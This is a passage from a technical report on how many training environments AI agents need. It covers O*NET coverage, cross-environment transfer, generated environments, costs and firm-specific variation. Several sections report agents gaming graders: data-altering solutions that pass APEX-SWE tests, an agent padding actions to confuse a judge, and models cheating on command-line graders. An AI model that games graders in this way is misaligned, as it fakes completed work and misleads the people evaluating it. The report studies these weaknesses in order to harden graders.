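From the top row to the bottom, U grows about 460-fold but k barely changes, because one office does the same amount of work however it is labeled. The last figure is close to the number of O*NET occupations, as expected, because each statement belongs to one occupation. Counting only the 10,045 statements that pass the loosest digital filter lowers it to 591.

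The minimums assume that every environment is as rich as the payroll office and that no two overlap. The small gain from adding 42 benchmarks to *GDPval* suggests that real environments overlap a lot, which would raise the number needed. A simulated company with many departments would lower it. TheAgentCompany's 175 tasks reach 23 general activities, compared with 14 for the payroll office.

### Touching a category and teaching it

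In the numbers so far, a category counts as covered if one task involves it, even though that task may test little of the category's work. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) maps 452 public benchmarks to O*NET's 41 general activities and finds that they reach 24. The other 17 are physical or managerial. "Assisting and Caring for Others" has 21 benchmarks, including a machine-translation test and several versions of a multiple-choice knowledge exam. "Developing Objectives and Strategies" has two, one of them the bar exam. A model could do well on all of these without having looked after a patient or planned anything for a company.

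Tasks in the same category can also differ greatly in difficulty. The original OSWorld and *OSWORLD 2.0* both test work in ordinary office software. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a corrected version of the original, whose tasks take a person about two minutes. Its best score on *OSWORLD 2.0*, where the median task takes about 1.6 hours, was 20.6%. OpenAI found a similar but smaller effect when it cut *GDPval* prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts, although the occupations and the type of work hadn't changed.

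Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* that a benchmark named for an occupation may sample only a small part of it. In one *GDPval* task, the model must build a tool to assess the risk of applicants for federal grants. The job also includes using the tool to review an application, getting the decision approved and filing the records, but the task ends when the model hands in the tool.

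Finer labels would expose more of these gaps, but they are harder to apply. Hua and colleagues consider O*NET's intermediate and detailed activities too fine for labelling benchmarks consistently, so they grouped task statements into 108 clusters and then into 18 broad activities, such as analysis, inspection and record-keeping. Even with 18 labels, reviewers found the boundary between record-keeping and carrying out a procedure relatively weak. So labels that people can apply reliably are likely to be too coarse for counting environments.

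Training also needs more tasks from each category than coverage does, because one task is enough to mark a task statement as reached but not to keep an agent learning. A map of labels can't show whether practice on that task transfers to the rest of the category.

The grader may not even check the work named in the task's label. Hua and colleagues examined all 25 public integration tasks in APEX-SWE, a programming benchmark, and found that in 13 an agent could alter the source data and still pass every test. In one, the agent has to upload a file of user records to cloud storage. Hua and colleagues wrote three scripts that passed all six of its tests. One uploaded only the first row, another scrambled every email address, and the third uploaded made-up users. An agent trained against those tests could learn to upload anything in the right format, and a coverage map would still list the task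 under record-keeping.

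## Training experiments: how far skill carries from one environment to another

To find out whether practice in one kind of work, such as payroll, makes a model better at another, such as insurance, researchers train it in some environments and test it in others it has never seen, called held-out environments. A transfer curve plots the score on the held-out environments against the number of training environments. If the curve climbs quickly, one environment covers many units of work, and r in the formula is high.

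The recent experiments below used small open models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, so their results are a better guide to the shape of the curve than to the scores a leading model would reach.

### Two precedents

CoinRun is a platform game in which a program generates the levels. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on new ones. With fewer than 4,000 training levels, the agents did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and some of the gap remained at 16,000. OpenAI later released Procgen, a set of 16 games that also have program-generated levels. Agents typically needed 500 to 1,000 training levels before they could handle new ones, and in some games as many as 10,000 to do equally well on new and familiar levels.

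A new level changes the layout but keeps the rules, so it resembles a variant (m in the formula) more than a new kind of work. The agents also started with no knowledge of the world, whereas a language model starts with general knowledge, such as what an invoice is.

Google's Flan project is closer to the question of r. In *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, Chung, Hou and colleagues (2022) trained language models to follow instructions using examples from up to 1,836 text tasks, such as translation and answering questions. They then tested the models on tasks outside the training set. Most of the improvement came from the first 282 tasks. The paper suggests that the later tasks may have added little variety, or that the training may mainly have taught the models to express what they already knew. Neither explanation implies that 282 tasks would be enough to teach an agent new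 skills, and Flan's tasks didn't require the models to act in a changing environment.

### Training in one environment and testing in another

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on r. The researchers trained models in one of five environments and tested them in all five: WebShop (online shopping), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (making items in a game based on Minecraft), ALFWorld (household chores described in text) and BabyAI (moving around a grid). The table shows how many points training in each environment added to the 7-billion-parameter model's score.

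| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** |

On average, a model gained 41.5 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the other four. Transfer was strongest between environments that needed similar skills. The model trained on SearchQA learned to write better search queries and pick out the relevant results, which also helped it in the web shop.

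Training on BabyAI reduced the model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the model came to depend on the list. A simulated payroll office that always showed the agent the valid next steps could cause the same problem, since most real software doesn't show them.

Training in several environments caused little forgetting. A model trained in WebShop scored 86.5 there, and 86.3 after further training in TextCraft. It also did slightly better in TextCraft than a model trained only there. Training in all five environments, one after another or mixed together, gave similar results. A developer can therefore add environments without the model losing much of what it learned earlier, but harmful lessons persist too. A model trained in TextCraft scored 38.3 in WebShop, and further training in BabyAI reduced this to 23.0.

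### What happens as environments are added

Four studies trained models on increasing numbers of environments. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, wrote 400 puzzle environments by hand, including sorting, Sudoku and integration, and set 50 aside for testing. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, used part of Agent World Model, the set of a thousand simulated applications. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-World*, built 1,978 environments around data from the web. The fourth study, *EnvFactory*, used its 85 sets of tools.

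| Study | Training environments | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 1, 4, 16, 256 | 50 unseen puzzles from the same collection | higher accuracy at each step |
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | 10, 100, 526 | three outside benchmarks | worse than no training at 10, better at 100, better again at 526 |
| Dong and colleagues | 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000, 1,978 | parts of three outside benchmarks | average rises from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after 500 |
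| *EnvFactory* | 50, 75, 85 | multi-step tool use in an outside benchmark | higher at each step, with a smaller gain after 75 |

Zeng and colleagues used the cleanest design. Each puzzle environment can generate unlimited problems, and every model trained under the same conditions, so the improvement must come from the variety of environments rather than extra practice material. Dong and colleagues do not say whether the models with more environments also had more training tasks. Their models also learned from 40,000 demonstrations before reinforcement learning.

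The flattening in the last two rows is hard to interpret because *EnvFactory* adds 25 environments in its first step and only 10 in its second. The second gain would probably be smaller even if each environment were equally useful.

The slowdown after 500 environments in Dong and colleagues' curve is more convincing, because the number of environments almost quadruples after that point. The model may have learned most of what there is to learn, the later environments may repeat the earlier ones, or an 8-billion-parameter model may have reached its limit. Only the first explanation would imply a high r, and it is the least likely. The trained model closed less than half of the gap to OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2, which averages about 63% on the same four tests. Half of the average gain came from one web search test, where the score rose from 7% to 47%.

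More environments don't always produce a better model. In *EnvFactory*'s own tests, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on its 85 environments had a higher average score than one trained on Agent World Model's 526 or EnvScaler's 191. The researcher Jiaxin Zhang concludes in an overview of the field, *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (2026), that beyond some point the choice of tasks matters more than their number.

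### Three tests of the same model

The results also depend on who runs the test. Three groups used τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, to test the 8-billion-parameter model that Wang, Xu and colleagues had trained on 526 environments.

| Tested by | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | 26.4% | 33.5% |
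| Dong and colleagues | 26.2% | 34.4% |
| *EnvFactory* | 32.3% | 28.4% |

On BFCL, a benchmark for calling software tools, Wang, Xu and colleagues report that training raised the score from 53.8 to 65.9. The other two groups found almost no change, although Dong and colleagues used a later version of the benchmark. A likely reason for the difference is that Wang, Xu and colleagues made the models reach every tool through two general commands, one to list the tools and one to call them. On one set of simple tasks, the untrained model scored 59.6 when it had to use these commands and 90.2 in Dong and colleagues' test. Much of the 12-point gain may therefore come from learning to use the two commands, which would help little in software that works differently.

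### Across applications, domains and task lengths

Agents can improve in some applications and not in others that seem similar. Dong and colleagues tested their 8-billion-parameter model on MCP-Mark, which uses real software services. The model's score rose from 4.8% to 19.1% on database tasks and from 3.3% to 13.3% on file tasks. It rose only from zero to 4.4% on GitHub, where programmers share code, and from zero to 3.6% on Notion, a note-taking application. It stayed at 4.0% on browser tasks.

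*EnvFactory* shows a similar split within customer service. Its training environments cover seven domains, including commerce and travel but not telecoms. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 32% to 44% on the airline tasks of τ²-bench and fell from 21.9% to 13.2% on the telecoms tasks. The missing domain may not fully explain the split, because the model hardly improved on the retail tasks even though the training set included commerce.

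None of these studies trained a model only on code and then tested it on office work. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) tested transfer from code to mathematics. It compared training on 25,000 real contest problems with training on 20,000 synthetic problems covering four kinds of coding exercise. The varied synthetic set gave better results on mathematics, which neither set included. It also gave better results on code when the model had ten attempts at each problem and needed only one to be right.

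Other studies have tested whether training on general tool use carries over to programming. Dong and colleagues report that their model improved on several programming benchmarks, but that a model trained on EnvScaler did worse on two of them than it had before that training. Practice with business software can therefore help or harm programming, depending on the environments.

Skill carries quite well from easy tasks to hard ones within one environment. When Xi and colleagues trained a model only on the easier half of the WebShop tasks, its score on the harder half rose from 17.4 to 77.5. The harder tasks use the same pages and commands, so the model had already learned most of what it needed.

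Skill transfers much less to long tasks in unfamiliar software. Wang, Xu and colleagues grouped BFCL tasks by the number of tool calls they need. The gain was 26.7 points on the simplest tasks, 15.3 on the middle group and 1.1 on the hardest. An average over many short tasks can therefore hide that the agent has learned little about longer ones, which make up much of office work.

### What large training mixes contain

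NVIDIA reports that it trained Nemotron 3 Super, one of its open models, by reinforcement learning with 21 graders, which it calls verifiers, and 37 datasets. The training included about 1.2 million attempts, an average of roughly 32,000 per dataset. The number of simulated settings may differ from both 21 and 37, because one grader that runs software tests could serve thousands of code repositories.

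The research mixes have more environments but few tasks in each. Dong and colleagues used about 5,000 tasks for reinforcement learning, or 2.5 per environment if they spread them evenly. Wang, Xu and colleagues used 3,315 tasks in 526 environments, or about six each. Dong and colleagues took their themes mainly from catalogues of software tools and from product documents, and sorted the results into 20 broad categories. Such a mix probably includes many kinds of software that developers have connected to AI but misses work that has no such software.

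Barber and Denain's interviewees want the tasks in a mix to have something in common. A researcher at one of the newer AI labs told them that tasks should "leverage common skills" and be similar. The transfer from SearchQA to WebShop suggests how this fits with the finding that variety helps, since the settings were different but both required searching. Developers therefore face a trade-off. A payroll office, a bookkeeping firm and an insurer share many skills, so training in one probably helps in the others, but together they cover less of the economy than three unrelated settings would.

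### Why tests from the same generator overstate transfer

In many studies, the same program or team makes both the training and test environments. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained agents to answer questions by searching a fictional world. The agents did about as well in a newly generated world that shared no facts with the first, and in one ten times larger. They couldn't have memorised the answers, so they had learned a way of searching. But the same program made all three worlds, so the test can't show how well the agents would search a company's disorganised files.

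Suppose a developer uses a program to generate 100 mock payroll offices, trains an agent in 80 and tests it in the other 20. Every office might keep working hours in one table and state the overtime rule in the instructions. An agent that scores 90% in the test offices may fail at a firm where some hours arrive by email and the overtime rule is in an old union contract. The test offices lack these difficulties, as the training offices do, so the score doesn't reflect them. The measured r is then the number of the program's offices that one environment covers, which may be far higher than the number of real offices it covers.

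According to Jiaxin Zhang, models trained on Endless Terminals, a set of generated command-line tasks, improved greatly on held-out tasks from the same set. But they transferred poorly to Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark written by hand, unless they had first learned from demonstrations. Besides the 50 unseen puzzles, Zeng and colleagues tested their model on six outside benchmarks of mathematics, code and logic. Training on all 400 puzzle environments transferred modestly to these benchmarks, raising the average score by 3.37 points, compared with 0.49 for continuing the model's earlier training with three times the computing power.

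Outside benchmarks can also overstate transfer if the training tasks resemble them. Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest this is one reason training with EnvScaler, whose builders started from existing sets of tasks, raises scores on τ²-bench but lowers them on their other two benchmarks. Jiaxin Zhang notes that developers rarely measure how similar their tasks are to the test. A stronger test would leave an entire kind of work, such as insurance, out of training and have a different team build the test environments.

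### How to read r from the results

Calculating r requires three scores for a unit of work that the agent hasn't practised: the score before any training, the score after training on other units, and the score after training on that unit directly. The share of the possible gain that comes from transfer is

f = (score after training elsewhere − score before) / (score after direct training − score before)

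Suppose an inventory has U units, and a developer builds environments for n of them. Each environment teaches its own unit fully, and the other U − n units get a share f of the possible gain. Together the environments cover n + (U − n) × f units. Dividing by n gives the number of units per environment:

r = 1 + (U/n − 1) × f

In Xi and colleagues' experiment, U is 5 and n is 1. Training the larger model added an average of 41.5 points in the environment it was trained on and 3.44 points in the others, so f is 3.44/41.5, or 0.083, and r is 1 + 4 × 0.083, or 1.33. For the 3-billion-parameter model, r is 1.26. Calculating f for each pair of environments before averaging raises the larger model's r to 1.49. Most of that increase comes from BabyAI, where direct training added only 21.8 points, so a small gain from training elsewhere is a large fraction of the direct gain.

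This method treats ten units that are each one-tenth learned as one fully learned unit. An employer wouldn't consider them equal, because an agent that is slightly better at ten jobs may still be unable to do any of them. A stricter method counts a unit as covered only if f is at least 0.8. None of the 20 pairs reaches that level (the highest is 0.61, from SearchQA to BabyAI), so r is 1.

With a full transfer curve, the developer can instead choose a required success rate, find the number of environments at which unseen units reach it, and divide U by that number. The example below uses the exponent of 0.44 that He and colleagues fitted for new worlds. It supposes that an agent trained in one environment succeeds on 20% of tasks in unseen occupations, and that unlimited environments would raise this to 80%. Their power law then gives

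success rate = 0.8 × 4^(−n^(−0.44))

With O*NET's 923 occupations as the inventory, the results are:

| Training environments (n) | Success in unseen occupations | r, if that success rate is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 923 |
| 5 | 40% | 185 |
| 39 | 61% | 24 |
| 187 | 70% | 4.9 |
| 905 | 75% | 1.0 |

The same curve gives an r of 185 or 1, depending on how reliable the agent has to be. Raising reliability from 61% to 70% takes almost five times as many environments, and raising it to 75% takes almost five times as many again. The exponent matters as much. If it were 0.28, the value He and colleagues found for changes in structure, reaching 61% would take 314 environments instead of 39.

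If the inventory were O*NET's 2,087 detailed activities instead of the occupations, r at 61% would be 54, but the developer would still need 39 environments, because r grows in proportion to the size of the inventory. This holds only if the training environments are a fair sample of the inventory, and none of the studies above drew its environments from O*NET. Nobody seems to have trained an agent on some of O*NET's work activities and tested it on the rest.

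Xi and colleagues' value of 1.3 is probably too low for office work, because their environments have less in common than two occupations that both use email and spreadsheets. The value of 24 is probably too high, since few employers would accept an agent that fails 39% of the time.

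## Generation studies: language models that write training tasks and environments

Agents seem to carry little skill from one kind of work to another, so a developer may need hundreds or thousands of environments. The number would matter much less if language models could write them. In *Agent World Model*, OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote 1,000 simulated applications for about $57 per hundred. At that rate, one environment for every task statement in O*NET would cost less than $11,000. The open questions are how many generated environments work and how much of O*NET's task inventory they cover.

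### Four ways to generate a task

The simplest method is to break something that works. SWE-smith, a 2025 system that Jiaxin Zhang describes in *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, installs a code repository, inserts a bug, and keeps the bug only if it makes at least one passing test fail. The original code is a known solution to the task, and the failing test becomes the grader. The same method would suit some office work. For example, a builder could take a correct payroll, change one overtime rate and ask the agent why an employee's pay is wrong.

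Other systems work backwards from a known solution. R2E-Gym starts from a programmer's bug fix, and a model writes the bug report that could have led to it. The fix shows that the task is solvable, and tests that fail without the fix and pass with it serve as the grader. AgentScaler applies a similar idea to business software. It links two tools if one's output can be the other's input, then follows the links to get a sequence of calls that forms a task. The grader compares the final database with the expected one. The written request is the weak point, because it may allow a correct answer that the grader rejects.

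*CodeMidas* (2026) creates training tasks from source code alone. An agent picks a feature whose results are visible from outside the program, writes a task to implement it and creates hidden tests. The tests are added to the container only for grading, and trial runs are used to filter the tasks before training.

A model can also write an application from scratch, including its database and tools. This is harder to check, because there is no working original to compare it with. Builders usually run the code and give any error message back to the model, but this shows only that the program runs. Some builders have a strong model try the tasks to find out whether they can be done. Endless Terminals, a generator of command-line tasks, samples 16 solutions per task and drops any task that the model never solves, which removes about half of the tasks that reach this step. A solved task can still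 have a bad grader, since the model may have passed by a shortcut.

The fourth method is to evolve existing tasks into harder ones. In Evol-Instruct, a model rewrites a task to add steps or constraints, or moves it to a new subject. The old grader may no longer fit, so the system has to verify the new version separately. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) compared four generation methods, including Evol-Instruct, and ran each until it had 100 accepted environments. Each method needed 194 to 210 drafts, so about half failed, and used 2.3 to 2.9 million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write).

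Rewriting a task doesn't always make it harder. *AutoGym* (2026) describes the difficulty of tasks generated in one pass as often "largely cosmetic," because models of similar ability can solve them despite the convoluted wording. Harder tasks also aren't always better for training. With pass-or-fail scoring, the learning signal is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This product is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time and about 0.02 when it succeeds 2% of the time. GenEnv therefore rewards its generator for tasks that the agent solves about half the time.

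*CrossEnv* (2026) combines environments to make long tasks, and produces 51,566 candidate tasks from 100 environments. It also tests the graders on a sample of 100 tasks. Replaying the known solution earned full marks, leaving out a required step didn't, and reordering harmless queries didn't change the score. These tests catch graders that are too lax or too strict about variations the builder thought of, but they can't catch shortcuts nobody anticipated.

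### A thousand applications from one pipeline

The generation process in *Agent World Model* has five steps:

1. Starting from the names of 100 popular websites, GPT-5 proposes applications in which users create and change records, such as a shop or a travel service. Filters remove near-duplicates and limit the most common categories.
2. GPT-5 writes ten user tasks for each application.
3. It designs the database that the tasks need and fills it with sample records.
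4. It writes the program through which the agent reads and changes the database. The average application has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code.
5. It writes a check for each task that compares the database before and after an attempt. A language model then reads the result of the check and the agent's actions, and decides the score.

More than 85% of the databases, records and programs ran on the first attempt, and GPT-5 could retry the others up to five times. GPT-5.1 reviewed 100 of the finished applications and found bugs in 74, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 found bugs in 83. Many of these bugs affected only unusual inputs, but GPT-5.1 judged that bugs blocked 14% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that they blocked 11.5%. For EnvScaler's 191 environments, their estimates were 57% and 47%.

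A model learns almost nothing from a task that a bug has made impossible, so such tasks mainly waste computing. The models trained in these applications never solved 24% to 28% of the tasks, presumably because some were broken and others were too hard for small models.

The scores are also imperfect. GPT-5.1 gave inconsistent verdicts on about 9% of 100 recorded attempts when it judged each one five times. Still, the 8-billion-parameter model scored higher on BFCL with the combined method (65.9) than with coded checks alone (60.0), probably because rigid checks reject some correct work.

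Writing an application as code also worked better than having a language model simulate it. When GPT-5 generated the response to each tool call, the same model scored 52.5 after training, slightly below its starting score of 53.8. The tasks and tools were the same, so the difference probably comes from the consistency of a real database.

### Volume in three fields

The largest collection of training tasks described here is much narrower. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL*, published in July 2026, combines 23 datasets totaling about 365,000 tasks, which the company calls environments. About 198,000 are in software engineering, 137,600 in search and 28,600 in command-line use. Models wrote some of the tasks, and others come from real pull requests or from benchmarks that people wrote.

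This collection of 365,000 tasks has no payroll, bookkeeping or customer-service software, though it is large enough to include almost 400 tasks for each of O*NET's 923 occupations. With one exception, the search tasks contain only questions and scoring, and the developer supplies the search tool. More than a third of the collection might therefore count as one or two environments if each simulated setting counts as one.

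The collection also shows how many published tasks are faulty. Prime Intellect checked several datasets by running each task's tests without changes, when they should fail, and with the reference fix, when they should pass. It repeated failed runs up to ten times to identify unreliable tests.

| Dataset | Tasks before checks | Tasks kept | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 1% |
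| SWE-Lego (real data) | 4,432 | 4,323 | 2% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 15% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 53% |
| SWE-rebench-V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 80% |

The high figure for SWE-rebench-V2 is partly due to the removal of whole programming languages whose software images were broken. The total of 365,000 still includes all 32,079 of its tasks, so fewer than that are usable. Most of these datasets had already been checked by their builders, and checking is easiest in this field.

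### Choosing environments from a list of occupations

Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything*, started from occupations instead of popular websites or code. They estimated how much of US GDP depends on each computer program:

GDP of a program = sum over occupations of (occupation's GDP × share of work on computers × software category's share × program's share)

For example, suppose an occupation accounts for $10 billion of GDP and does 90% of its work on computers. If payroll software takes 40% of that work and one product has a quarter of the market, the occupation adds $0.9 billion to that product's figure. A language model with web access estimated the last two shares, so they are rough.

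This gave a catalogue of about 16,600 programs. Only about 3,400 could run in a simulation, because the others needed a paid licence, an online account or special hardware, or had no graphical interface. When an important program could not run, the researchers looked for the closest alternative that could, so an agent might learn payroll on a free program that few employers use. From the 3,400 they chose 200, including some from each of the 22 major occupational groups.

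Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 then installed each program, loaded realistic data and took screenshots as evidence that it worked. A separate copy of the model audited the evidence. Without the audit, the builder often stopped early, used placeholder data or left the software on the wrong screen. An expensive model wrote a few example tasks per program and a cheaper one used them to write many more, for a total of over 10,000.

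The researchers trained a small model to imitate successful attempts by a stronger one. Its performance rose with the number of programs in the training set, and it improved on programs it hadn't seen. This is evidence that breadth helps, though it comes from imitation rather than reinforcement learning. Using real software also avoids the errors that a copy might introduce by behaving differently. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) extends the selection method to simulations of physical work, which could eventually raise d, the share of work that software can host.

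### Whether cheap tasks waste computing power

In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of Mechanize, which sells environments, argue that labs waste computing when they train on cheaply generated tasks. They expected one attempt at a task to use about 500,000 tokens within a year, which would cost $7.50 at Grok 4's price of $15 per million tokens. At 64 attempts per task, the computing would cost $480, or $2,400 if the lab reused the task in five training runs. They argue that spending only $100 on the task itself would then make little sense. In August 2025 they forecast that within about a year, labs would prefer quality to quantity and pay a few thousand dollars per task.

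Paying more for better tasks makes sense if cheap tasks are much worse. Suppose a model learns nothing from half of the cheap ones. The lab then spends $4,800 on computing for each useful task instead of $2,400, so it could pay up to $2,400 for a task that is certain to be useful and be no worse off. But a lab can test tasks before training on them. Sixteen trial attempts would cost $120, or $240 per accepted task if half fail, which is a tenth of the $2,400. Testing therefore removes most of the waste from impossible tasks. It doesn't help with tasks that are solvable but repetitive or easy to cheat on, and these are the main reason to buy expensive tasks.

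The $2,400 may also be too high. The API price measures what a lab gives up only if it could sell all of that computing to customers. API customers also usually pay less for the text a model reads, such as the contents of files, than for the text it writes, and each transcript contains both. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) guesses that computing costs between $10 and $1,000 for a hard software task. It agrees that labs could reasonably spend a similar amount on the task itself, and calculates that $1 billion would buy 10 million tasks at $100 each or 100,000 at $10,000. Even 100,000 tasks would be over 100 for each O*NET occupation.

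No price data published since then seem to show what labs were paying per task by August 2026, so the spending forecast is unconfirmed. The evidence on methods is mixed. According to *Agent World Model*, DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, used an automated process that made thousands of environments, so at least one large developer was still pursuing quantity. Academic groups have also continued to generate tasks in large numbers, but they train small models, for which computing costs much less per task, so their choices are weak evidence of what a leading lab should do.

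### Duplicates, weak graders and undocumented work

The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) concludes that once environments are easy to write, the problem is keeping each one correct and the collection diverse. Diversity is hard to measure. *Agent World Model* compared the code of its applications and found no duplicated functions between them, and their descriptions did not become less varied as the collection grew. However, its process deliberately selects applications built around creating and changing records. Booking a flight and ordering a sofa may use different code but require the same few steps, so the collection could teach far fewer skills than it has programs.

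Graders are a more serious problem, because training rewards an agent for finding their weaknesses. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that learned to fill its actions with irrelevant material that confused the judging model, until the builders added a further check. Prime Intellect has seen its own agents cheat, and now hides test files until scoring. It also warns that tests from real pull requests may reject a correct fix because they require a particular error message or function name. Running the reference fix can't reveal this problem, because that fix always passes its own tests.

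Models can repair some weak graders. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), weaker models revised the graders of 295 command-line tasks that Claude Opus 5 had been able to cheat on. Opus 5 then tried three times to cheat on each task, and failed every time on 201 of them (68%). Some of those 201 may still be vulnerable, because an agent makes far more than three tries in training.

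Generators also depend on what people have written down. A model can build a payroll office from tax guides and software manuals, but it is less likely to reproduce what a particular firm does when a supervisor's notes contradict a time sheet, because firms rarely publish such things. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes a partial solution. The team recorded people using real applications and revised its copies of those applications, usually three to five times, until the visible behaviour matched. It made only six applications this way, preferring depth to number. Recording people at work could supply missing facts for other jobs too, but someone has to get access to each workplace.

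In the formula for the number of environments, low-cost generation therefore helps most with m, the variants of work that is already well documented. It helps much less with kinds of work that no public source describes, or with increasing the share of work that a grader can score.

### How well models build environments now

Redwood Research doubted in 2025 that AI systems could soon build high-quality environments mostly on their own. It guessed that engineers need a few days to build a new class of environment, and that a model would have to complete day-long tasks at least 80% of the time to do the same. It expected models to reach that level in about three years, with AI helping people more and more in the meantime.

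Models have since made a lot of progress on the more mechanical parts. Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *AgentMercury*, gave models 30 short business descriptions and asked for a complete simulated company with several connected services for each. Twelve automatic checks tested the structure of each result. Claude Opus 4.8 passed all twelve for 25 of the 30 descriptions, and GPT-5.4 did so for 20. GPT-5.4 typically failed by putting both halves of a rule that should connect two services into a single service, such as recording an employee's departure and the final payment in the same system. The open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B passed all twelve checks for only one description, but after training on examples of the construction process it passed them for 25. The trained model's score fell to three when the prompt also included instructions and a sample environment, so it may have learned a narrow routine.

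The checks test whether a simulated company is consistent, which is a lower standard than resembling a real one. Training results provide some further evidence. Jeong and Yoon generated 4,783 companies in 14 industries and 43,300 tasks. A training run used 3,200 of the tasks over 200 steps. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, an independent benchmark of office work, training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 12.3 to 15.7 and the larger Qwen model's from 24.8 to 28.1. The larger model improved in all eight areas of the benchmark, while the smaller one got worse at customer service.

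The smaller model gained much more in a mathematics competition, where its score rose from 45.9 to 56.0. Practice with invoices and staff records probably didn't teach it mathematics. During training, the model also learned to finish more answers before reaching the length limit, which would help on almost any test. Some of the gain on office work may have the same cause. Even after training in the simulated companies, the larger model scored below 30 on office tasks, and the study doesn't show how much of this was due to the limits of the companies and how much to those of the model.

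## Workplace evidence: how much differs from one firm to the next

Two firms with 200 employees each can run payroll quite differently. At one, the clerk uses ADP Workforce Now, managers approve overtime inside the program, and a handbook sets out the rules. At the other, the clerk uses QuickBooks, managers approve overtime by email, and the clerk knows that the warehouse supervisor tends to round hours up. Both clerks do the same O*NET task, "Compute wages and deductions, and enter data into computers." In the formula, m is the number of versions of the payroll environment that a developer would have to build to train an agent that can work at both firms and at others it has never seen.

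Firms differ in their tools, procedures (who approves what, which formats they use, how they treat exceptions) and context (what particular people know and have already decided). m would be 1 if an agent could look all of this up when it started work, and close to the number of firms if it had to practise at each one in advance.

### What an agent can look up

| Source of variation | Payroll example | Where the agent can find it | What it has to learn in training |
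|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | which payroll program the firm uses | menus, manuals, descriptions of commands | how to use an unfamiliar program without guessing |
| Procedures | overtime needs two approvals | a handbook, forms, past approvals | to look for the rule and follow it |
| Context | the supervisor rounds hours up | old emails, a colleague's answer, or nowhere | to notice that something is missing, and ask |

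The last column is much the same at every firm. An agent that trains in several mock firms has little use for their rules afterwards, but it can learn how to find the rules of the next firm. On this view, m is the number of firms an agent has to train in before it can reliably find the rules of a new one.

Practice at a single firm can teach habits that are wrong elsewhere. Turing's simulated calendar service, Calendar Gym, is an example. Turing's *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026) includes a sample reward function that gives an agent slightly more credit for editing an existing permission than for creating a new one. A company that wants a new, dated permission for every project would need the opposite habit. If the builder wrote the preference into a company policy and varied it between training tasks, the agent would have to read the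 policy.

Procedures are therefore the easiest of the three to vary. A program can change the overtime threshold, the approver and the deadline for each training task, and the grader can use the same settings to calculate the right answer. Exceptions that contradict the handbook are harder, because a builder has to know they exist.

### How many software products a developer would need

Markets for business software tend to have a few large products and many small ones. Salesforce sells the most software for customer records, but the research firm IDC has put its share of the world market at only a little over a fifth in recent years. An environment that copied only Salesforce would not match the software most firms use.

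Suppose five payroll products are used by 30%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of firms, and dozens of small products share the remaining 20%. One variant would match the software of 30% of firms, three would match 65%, and five would match 80%. Matching the rest could take dozens more.

Firms also combine products. Okta, which sells software for logging in to other software, reported in *Businesses at Work 2025* that its average customer used 101 applications. Okta counts only the applications that customers connect to its service, and its customers are probably larger than the average firm. Even a mock office that uses ten kinds of software, with three common products to choose from for each, has 3^10, or 59,049, possible combinations. No developer will build them all, so an agent has to learn products separately or learn to handle unfamiliar ones.

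Some builders make a separate environment for each product. Calendar Gym reproduces the programming interface of Google Calendar, with more than 25 commands. Turing has a different calendar, *TimeGrid*, with 31 tasks, and an environment for booking meetings, MeetSync, with 30. All three are for scheduling. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, passed 49% of attempts in TimeGrid and 44% in MeetSync. The tasks differ as well as the software, so we can't tell from these scores how much a change of product matters.

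Calendar Gym's errors are more informative. Turing sorted 500 failed commands by cause:

| Cause | Share of failed commands |
|---|---|
| right command, wrong details | 51% |
| wrong command | 23% |
| right command and details, wrong order | 18% |
| other, such as a time-out or a login problem | 8% |

The largest category of errors included leaving out the calendar's identifier and giving someone the role "admin" when the program's term was "owner." The required details are specific to one product, and another calendar might well use "admin." An agent can usually find them in the command's description. Turing recommends checking a command's details and putting examples in the agent's instructions, neither of which requires training on that calendar.

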